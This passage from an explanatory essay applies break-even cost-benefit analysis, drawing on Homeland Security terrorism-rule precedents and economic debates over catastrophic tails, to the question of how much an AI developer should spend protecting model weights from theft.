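This method doesn't tell the developer which attacker to choose. RAND's report on protecting training techniques, which uses similar levels, calls its framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". If moving from level 4 to level 5 costs an extra $1 billion a year, the developer still has to estimate what a theft by the most capable states would cost and how likely the extra spending is to prevent it.

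The nuclear industry divides responsibility for defense between operators and the government in a way that suits AI poorly. Since 1967 an NRC regulation has excused reactor operators from designing their plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. Operators defend against the design basis threat, and the country's armed forces are responsible for the rest. That division makes sense for a bombing raid, but foreign hackers can reach a developer's network without encountering the armed forces. A developer that relies entirely on the government to stop state attackers may therefore have no protection from them.

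A company can't do everything alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for the highest security level. Some of them imitate government security where ordinary commercial methods may fall short, and the draft notes where the government itself may eventually have to step in.

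## Can the test be run without a full price?

A developer can decide whether to move up a security level without knowing exactly how much harm a theft would do. Break-even analysis calculates how large the harm would have to be to justify the move, and people then judge whether a theft would plausibly do that much.

The test requires a measure if its net cost is no more than the disproportion factor, times the fall in the yearly chance of theft, times the harm per theft. Rearranging this gives

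break-even harm = net cost per year ÷ (disproportion factor × fall in yearly chance of theft)

If a measure has a net cost of $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by 2 percentage points, the break-even harm at a factor of 1 is $200 million ÷ 0.02, or $10 billion. It falls to $3.3 billion at a factor of 3 and $1 billion at a factor of 10. Someone who is sure that a theft would do more than $10 billion of harm can require the measure without deciding whether the harm would be $20 billion or $200 billion.

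The right figure to compare with the threshold is the average harm over all the ways a theft could turn out. An expert who says a theft would most likely do less than $1 billion of harm hasn't shown whether the measure passes. In the earlier liability example, 99% of thefts did only $1 billion of harm, but rare disasters raised the average to about $21 billion, so the measure would pass at all three factors.

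### How Homeland Security came to use the method

The White House budget office (OMB) prefers agencies to put money values on both the costs and the benefits of a major rule. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) describes two fallbacks. An agency that can count the benefits but not price them can use cost-effectiveness analysis, which measures the cost of meeting a target. If it can't count them, it can use break-even analysis to estimate how large the benefits must be to justify the rule's cost.

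US Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, turned to break-even analysis in 2005, when OMB began to look harder at the agency's security rules. Jennifer Baxter of the consulting firm Industrial Economics explained why at a workshop that her firm and RAND held in 2011. She said that there had been too few attacks to predict future ones, new risk models took too long to build, and existing models often relied on classified information. There was also little interest in detailed analysis, because people generally felt that any rule that might prevent another 11 September was worth its cost.

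The department has used the method in two ways. For a proposed programme to control ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be made into explosives, it took the losses from the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and calculated how often the programme would have to prevent a similar attack to offset its cost. For rules that might affect many kinds of attack, Customs and Border Protection has instead taken an estimate of all terrorism losses in a year and calculated what share of them the rule would have to prevent.

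### What would border documents have to achieve?

*Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007) gives the fullest example of the broader approach. It examines a US government proposal to require American citizens returning by land from Canada or Mexico to carry a passport, a new passport card or a trusted-traveller card. At the time, they could return without a passport. Industrial Economics estimated that the preferred version of the rule would cost $360 million a year. This covered the price of the documents, the value of trips people would no longer make, and border equipment and inspections.

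To estimate the losses from terrorism, LaTourrette and Willis used a model that the company Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers. Twice a year, experts judge how likely terrorists are to attack, and how likely they are to choose each city, type of target and method. The model includes more than 3,000 targets and 37 methods, from a 600-pound bomb to a 5-kiloton nuclear weapon. For each combination of target and method, it multiplies the chance of a successful attack by the casualties and property damage that would follow. In the standard estimate, the results add up to an average of 450 deaths, 8,350 injuries and $1.3 billion of property losses a year.

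LaTourrette and Willis then priced the casualties. They tried values of $3 million and $6 million for a statistical life, and they priced injuries by medical bills and lost work, by the extra pay that workers demand for risky jobs, or by the loss in quality of life. Depending on the method, terrorism cost $2.1 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The break-even formula is

required cut in terrorism risk = yearly cost of the rule ÷ yearly loss without the rule

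With a loss of $2.7 billion, the rule would have to cut the risk by $360 million ÷ $2.7 billion, or 13%. LaTourrette and Willis repeated the calculation with half and double the standard risk:

| How casualties are priced | Half the standard risk | Standard risk | Double the standard risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical bills and lost work | 35% | 17% | 8.7% |
| Risky-job pay, $3 million per life | 26% | 13% | 6.6% |
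| Quality of life, $6 million per life | 14% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

The top row probably overstates the required cut, because it counts medical bills and lost work but not pain and suffering. The insurers' model also covers workers but not customers, passers-by or government employees, and it omits wider economic disruption. Including these would raise the losses and lower the required cut. On the other hand, the cost estimate leaves out any trade with Canada and Mexico that the rule might discourage.

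The baseline of 450 deaths a year is hard to check because rare, very large attacks account for much of such an average. Terrorists have killed far fewer people a year in the United States since then, but a long run of quieter years doesn't show that the baseline was wrong.

LaTourrette and Willis also started from a single kind of attack. The average loss across the model's 740 nuclear scenarios is $42 billion. Using a higher cost for the rule, $425 million a year, they calculated that it would pay for itself by preventing one such explosion every 100 years. For the worst scenario, which costs $625 billion, preventing one every 1,400 years would be enough. But a rule can't prevent more attacks than would otherwise happen. If terrorists would set off a nuclear bomb in an American city only once in 10,000 years, no border rule could prevent one every century.

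The rule took effect at land borders in 2009. LaTourrette and Willis had not estimated whether it would cut the risk by 13%, 3.5% or nothing, and they acknowledged that break-even analysis shows only what a rule needs to achieve. They also weighed costs and benefits equally. A disproportion factor of 10 would lower the required cut from 13% to 1.3%. A cut that small is more plausible, though it would be even harder to verify.

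### Criticisms and repairs

The nuclear example illustrates one of Baxter's main criticisms. When nobody knows the baseline chance of an attack, it's hard to tell whether a rule could prevent enough attacks to justify its cost. The same problem applies to weight theft, because a measure can't cut the yearly chance of theft by 2 percentage points if that chance was only 1%. The analysis therefore has to state the chance before and after the measure, not only the difference.

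Attackers can also switch methods or targets. The National Academies note that a bomber who can't get the chemicals might use a vehicle, a gun or a knife. If a quarter of the thieves stopped by a measure robbed another developer instead, the net reduction would be 1.5 points rather than 2, and the break-even harm at a factor of 3 would rise from $3.3 billion to $4.4 billion.

The most common failing may be to calculate a threshold without comparing it with evidence. A threshold of one attack every ten years, for example, is of little use on its own. Farrow and Shapiro found that Homeland Security's version of the method also relied on unstated assumptions. Baxter thought the method was most useful at the extremes, such as when a rule costs so much compared with what is at risk that it could hardly be worthwhile.

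James Hammitt of Harvard told the workshop that break-even analysis uses the same information as cost-benefit analysis and only arranges it differently. It treats the least certain input as the unknown. That's usually the change in the chance of an attack for terrorism and the harm for weight theft, though the fall in the chance of theft is uncertain too. If security testers think the fall could be from 1 to 4 percentage points, the break-even harm at a factor of 3 ranges from $6.7 billion down to $1.7 billion, and the analyst should give the whole range.

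Several people at the workshop suggested asking experts how likely the true value is to lie above the threshold. The organisers should ask for ranges as well as best guesses, and test the experts with questions whose answers are already known. One participant warned that if the experts don't know, asking them won't help. For weight theft, it would also be sensible to ask for estimates of the harm before revealing the threshold, so that nobody adjusts a figure to get the verdict they want.

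RAND's researchers proposed a simpler check called a logic model, a diagram of the steps by which a rule should produce its benefit. For example, cutting the number of employees who can copy the weights leaves fewer people to bribe, which should make theft less likely. The diagram can expose a measure that wouldn't work. If every employee could still download the weights through another system, restricting the main one would achieve little, whatever numbers went into the formula.

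One participant also saw value in presenting the threshold next to a best estimate. If the best estimate of the harm is $21 billion and the threshold is $3.3 billion, the estimate could be six times too high and the measure would still pass.

### Does the $200 million measure pass?

The earlier worked examples put the harm from misuse at about $0.67 billion per theft and the harm from a faster race at $20 billion. These are the verdicts on the measure:

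| Disproportion factor | Break-even harm | Misuse alone ($0.67 billion) | Misuse and race ($20.67 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | Fails | Passes |
| 3 | $3.3 billion | Fails | Passes |
| 10 | $1 billion | Fails | Passes |

The result here depends on whether the race is counted, not on the choice of factor, which lawyers and regulators have argued about for decades. If only misuse is counted, the measure would need a factor of about 15 to pass, and HSE considers factors above 10 unlikely.

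Changing one input at a time shows how firm these verdicts are:

| Change | Misuse alone passes at | Misuse and race pass at |
|---|---|---|
| None | No factor | 1, 3 and 10 |
| Net cost of $100 million instead of $200 million | 10 | 1, 3 and 10 |
| Net cost of $400 million | No factor | 1, 3 and 10 |
| Fall of half a point instead of 2 points | No factor | 3 and 10 |
| Nine months of access and lead instead of four | 10 | 1, 3 and 10 |
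| Cybercrime up 3% instead of 1% | 10 | 1, 3 and 10 |
| Yearly chance of a pandemic up 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 | 3 and 10 | 1, 3 and 10 |
| Each month of lead cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 | No factor | 10 |
| Each month of lead cuts it by 1 in a million | No factor | No factor |

Without the race, the measure fails only narrowly at a factor of 10, and a modest change to several of the inputs would reverse the result. The pandemic estimate matters most, because nobody has measured it and a tenfold increase would also reverse the result at a factor of 3. But none of these changes brings the harm from misuse near the $10 billion needed at a factor of 1.

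With the race included, halving or doubling the cost doesn't change any of the results. The race estimate can change them all, and people could reasonably disagree about it by much more than a factor of ten. Counting only losses in the developer's own country has a smaller effect. If a third of the harm fell there, the measure would fail at a factor of 1 but still pass at 3 and 10.

An analyst can also work out how large the race estimate has to be to justify the measure. At a factor of 3, misuse accounts for $0.67 billion of the required $3.3 billion, so the race has to account for $2.7 billion. With four lost months and a $50 trillion catastrophe, each month of lead would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 75,000. The required reduction would be about 1 in 21,000 at a factor of 1 and about 1 in 600,000 at a factor of 10. These figures are still hard to judge, but critics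 have a specific claim to dispute. Someone who thinks long leads make the world more dangerous would put that reduction below zero and reject the measure unless misuse alone justified it.

Counting the race can also weaken the case for security, because a measure that slows research uses up some of the lead it protects. A 1% slowdown would cost $600 million a year at the example's $5 billion per month of lead. This exceeds the $400 million of lead the measure saves, so the measure would fail at every factor. With a 0.5% slowdown, the net benefit including misuse would be about $113 million a year, and the measure would fail at a factor of 1 but pass at 3.

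### Has anything been counted twice?

The $20.67 billion leaves out the developer's lost profits, which the net cost already reflects, and any profit that merely moves from one company to another.

The pandemic in the misuse estimate and the catastrophe in the race estimate could overlap, so both estimates might include the same deaths. For example, a thief's copy might help someone make a pathogen, while the leader, hurrying to stay ahead, releases a model that could have helped the same person. Removing the pandemic from the misuse estimate lowers the total only from $20.67 billion to $20.33 billion, so the verdicts stay the same.

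A developer can also easily count caution twice. If it already assumes the worst plausible harm, it shouldn't have to add HSE's margin for uncertain inputs.

### When the harm has no limit

The race estimate assumes a catastrophe that costs $50 trillion, but a worse one is possible. If the possible harm has no limit, the average harm may be infinite. Every measure that reduces the chance of theft would then pass the test, whatever it cost.

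This can happen even if each disaster is much less likely than the one before it. Suppose a theft has a 1 in 10 chance of doing $10 billion of harm, a 1 in 100 chance of doing $100 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, and so on. Each outcome adds $1 billion to the average, so a list that never ends has no finite total. The next table starts from the same 1 in 10 chance of $10 billion and varies how quickly the larger disasters become less likely:

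| Each outcome is ten times as bad and | Average harm, outcomes up to $1 trillion | Average harm, outcomes up to $100 trillion | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-twentieth as likely | $1.75 billion | $1.94 billion | $2 billion |
| one-tenth as likely | $3 billion | $5 billion | Infinite |
| one-fifth as likely | $7 billion | $31 billion | Infinite |

In the middle row, the $200 million measure fails at a factor of 3 if the analyst counts losses only up to $1 trillion, but passes if the analyst counts them up to $100 trillion. Records of past thefts could not establish which row is right, because all three rows assume the same chance of a $10 billion loss and differ only in the rarer events.

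In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a similar problem can arise even though a society can't lose more than everything it has. He called this result the dismal theorem. It depends partly on a "fat tail", meaning that the chance of an outcome shrinks only slowly as the outcome gets worse. Weitzman argued that limited data produce fat tails, because people can't rule out that they have badly underestimated a danger.

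The theorem also depends on how much an extra dollar is worth to people who have lost nearly everything. In one common formula, a dollar is worth 100 times as much when consumption falls to a tenth of its usual level, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to a hundredth. If each further tenfold fall is a tenth as likely as the one before, it adds ten times as much as the one before to the expected value of an extra dollar. The sum grows without limit, so society should apparently give up almost anything now to have a little more in the worst case.

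The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It implies that people would pay without limit to remove even a tiny chance of total ruin, but they don't behave that way. Robert Pindyck, another economist, pointed out that the infinity disappears once the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit. He also noted that society faces several possible catastrophes and can't spend its whole income on each.

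The critics seem right that the infinity comes from the formula and not from anything people know about the world. But Weitzman accepted that some limit must apply. He was more concerned that the answer depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit, and that concern still holds. Carolyn Kousky of the research institute Resources for the Future drew a similar lesson for terrorism at the 2011 workshop. She warned that formulas that suit ordinary losses may work badly at the extremes, but she thought the theorem showed that making the worst outcomes less likely can be enormously valuable.

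Infinity can also appear on both sides of the calculation for weight theft. Suppose a long lead carries some chance of a permanent dictatorship, and the analyst puts no limit on that harm either. A measure that protects the lead would then both avert and cause infinite expected harm, and the difference between them is undefined.

### Capping the harm or showing it separately

One response is to cap the loss. Valuing each of 8 billion people at the American figure of $14.2 million would put the deaths of everyone alive at about $114,000 trillion, but a cap that high isn't much help. At a factor of 10, the $200 million measure would pass if a theft raised the chance of human extinction by 1 in 114 million, and nobody can say whether the true figure is above or below that. A lower cap, such as $50 trillion, makes the calculation more usable but ignores the difference between a terrible catastrophe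 and extinction. The analyst should therefore state the cap and try at least one other.

Reporting the result with and without the extreme outcomes seems more informative. In the worked case, ordinary cybercrime does $0.33 billion of harm, adding a pandemic brings the total to $0.67 billion, and adding the race brings it to $20.67 billion. A board approving the measure would then know it was paying mainly for protection against a catastrophe that might never happen.

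It could still be right to pay for a measure whose average benefit doesn't exceed its cost. LaTourrette and Willis warn that average losses alone can mislead when rare disasters matter. They suggest that such a measure may be justifiable if it limits the worst possible loss and that loss would be catastrophic or irreversible. A board that relies on this argument should say so, because the measure has failed the ordinary calculation.

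### Buying the cheapest protection first

A developer can avoid valuing the harm for a while by ranking measures according to how much they reduce the risk per dollar. Suppose it has four options:

| Measure | Net cost per year | Fall in yearly chance of theft | Cost per point | Break-even harm at factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer employees with access | $10 million | 1 point | $10 million | $1 billion |
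| Limits on outgoing data | $30 million | 1 point | $30 million | $3 billion |
| Specially secured hardware | $200 million | 2 points | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Isolated network | $500 million | 1 point | $500 million | $50 billion |

The developer should start with the first measure on the list. Someone who puts the harm at $2 billion and someone who puts it at $200 billion would both buy it, so their disagreement needn't delay the purchase. With $50 million to spend, the developer should buy the first two measures.

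The ranking doesn't determine how many measures to adopt. At a factor of 10, misuse alone would justify the first two measures, while misuse and the race together would justify all four. At a factor of 1, only the isolated network would still fail with the race included. Alternatively, a government could set a maximum yearly chance of theft, and the developer could work down the list until it met that limit. Kousky suggested that economics may be best suited to finding the cheapest way to meet such a target, though somebody still has to choose the target.

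The figures in such a table also change as the developer buys security measures. If the chance of theft is 5% and two measures would each independently stop half of all attempts, the first cuts the chance by 2.5 percentage points and the second by only 1.25. Other measures work only together. Locking one of two doors may achieve almost nothing until the other is locked, so the developer should rank the two locks as a package. It could reasonably start by grouping the controls on RAND's list for security level 3 by the method of attack they address. It would then have to estimate how much each group costs and how much it reduces the risk.

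The value of cutting the chance of theft by one percentage point also depends on when the theft would happen. With a four-month lag, a thief who steals a model three months before its release gains seven months, while one who steals it on release day gains four. If harm is proportional to the months gained, a one-point cut in the chance of the earlier theft is worth 1.75 times as much as the same cut for the later one. The developer can use this ratio without knowing the dollar value of the harm from each month gained.

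### What should a written analysis record?

A reviewer can challenge a verdict only by seeing which number to attack. The most useful page of the analysis may therefore be a list of the values at which the verdict would change. This is the list for the $200 million measure at a factor of 3, counting both misuse and the race:

| Input | Assumed value | The measure fails if the value is |
|---|---|---|
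| Net cost per year | $200 million | above $1.24 billion |
| Fall in yearly chance of theft | 2 points | below about 0.3 points |
| Added access and lead lost | 4 months | below about 20 days |
| Cut in the chance of catastrophe per month of lead | 1 in 10,000 | below about 1 in 75,000 |
| Rise in cybercrime | 1% | no value changes the verdict |
| Rise in the yearly chance of a pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | no value above zero changes the verdict |

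The list shows that a reviewer needn't spend a week on the cybercrime statistics. For each input, the analysis should also give the source and a range, and say whether it's a measurement, an expert's judgment or an assumption made for the calculation. The $50 trillion figure for a catastrophe, for example, is an assumption.

The numbers make sense only alongside several decisions that the analysis should also record:

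- which model the measure protects, from which attackers, and the chance of theft before and after
- the alternatives that the developer considered, including doing nothing, and why it rejected them
- how the measure is supposed to prevent theft, and where thieves might go instead
- whose losses count, and how the analyst avoided counting any of them twice
- the disproportion factor, the cap on harm, and the results with and without the catastrophe

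The record should also name the person who made the final decision. Feakins and colleagues describe how safety engineers document the risk that remains after every precaution, and how a "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. In the worked case, the annual chance of theft would fall from 5% to 3%. Someone at the developer would have to accept the remaining 3% in writing, although most of the people at risk work elsewhere.

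Some of this could help a thief, particularly the estimates of which attacks would succeed. The developer could publish the costs, the harm estimates and the verdict, and show the rest to an outside reviewer who is required to keep it secret. The workshop participants thought Customs and Border Protection could similarly publish more of its analysis without revealing its sources or weaknesses.

Finally, the estimate goes out of date. If a theft on release day would give the thief four months of added access, a theft three months later would give only one. The developer should redo the calculation before each major release, and sooner if someone publishes an equally capable model or security testers find a new way in.
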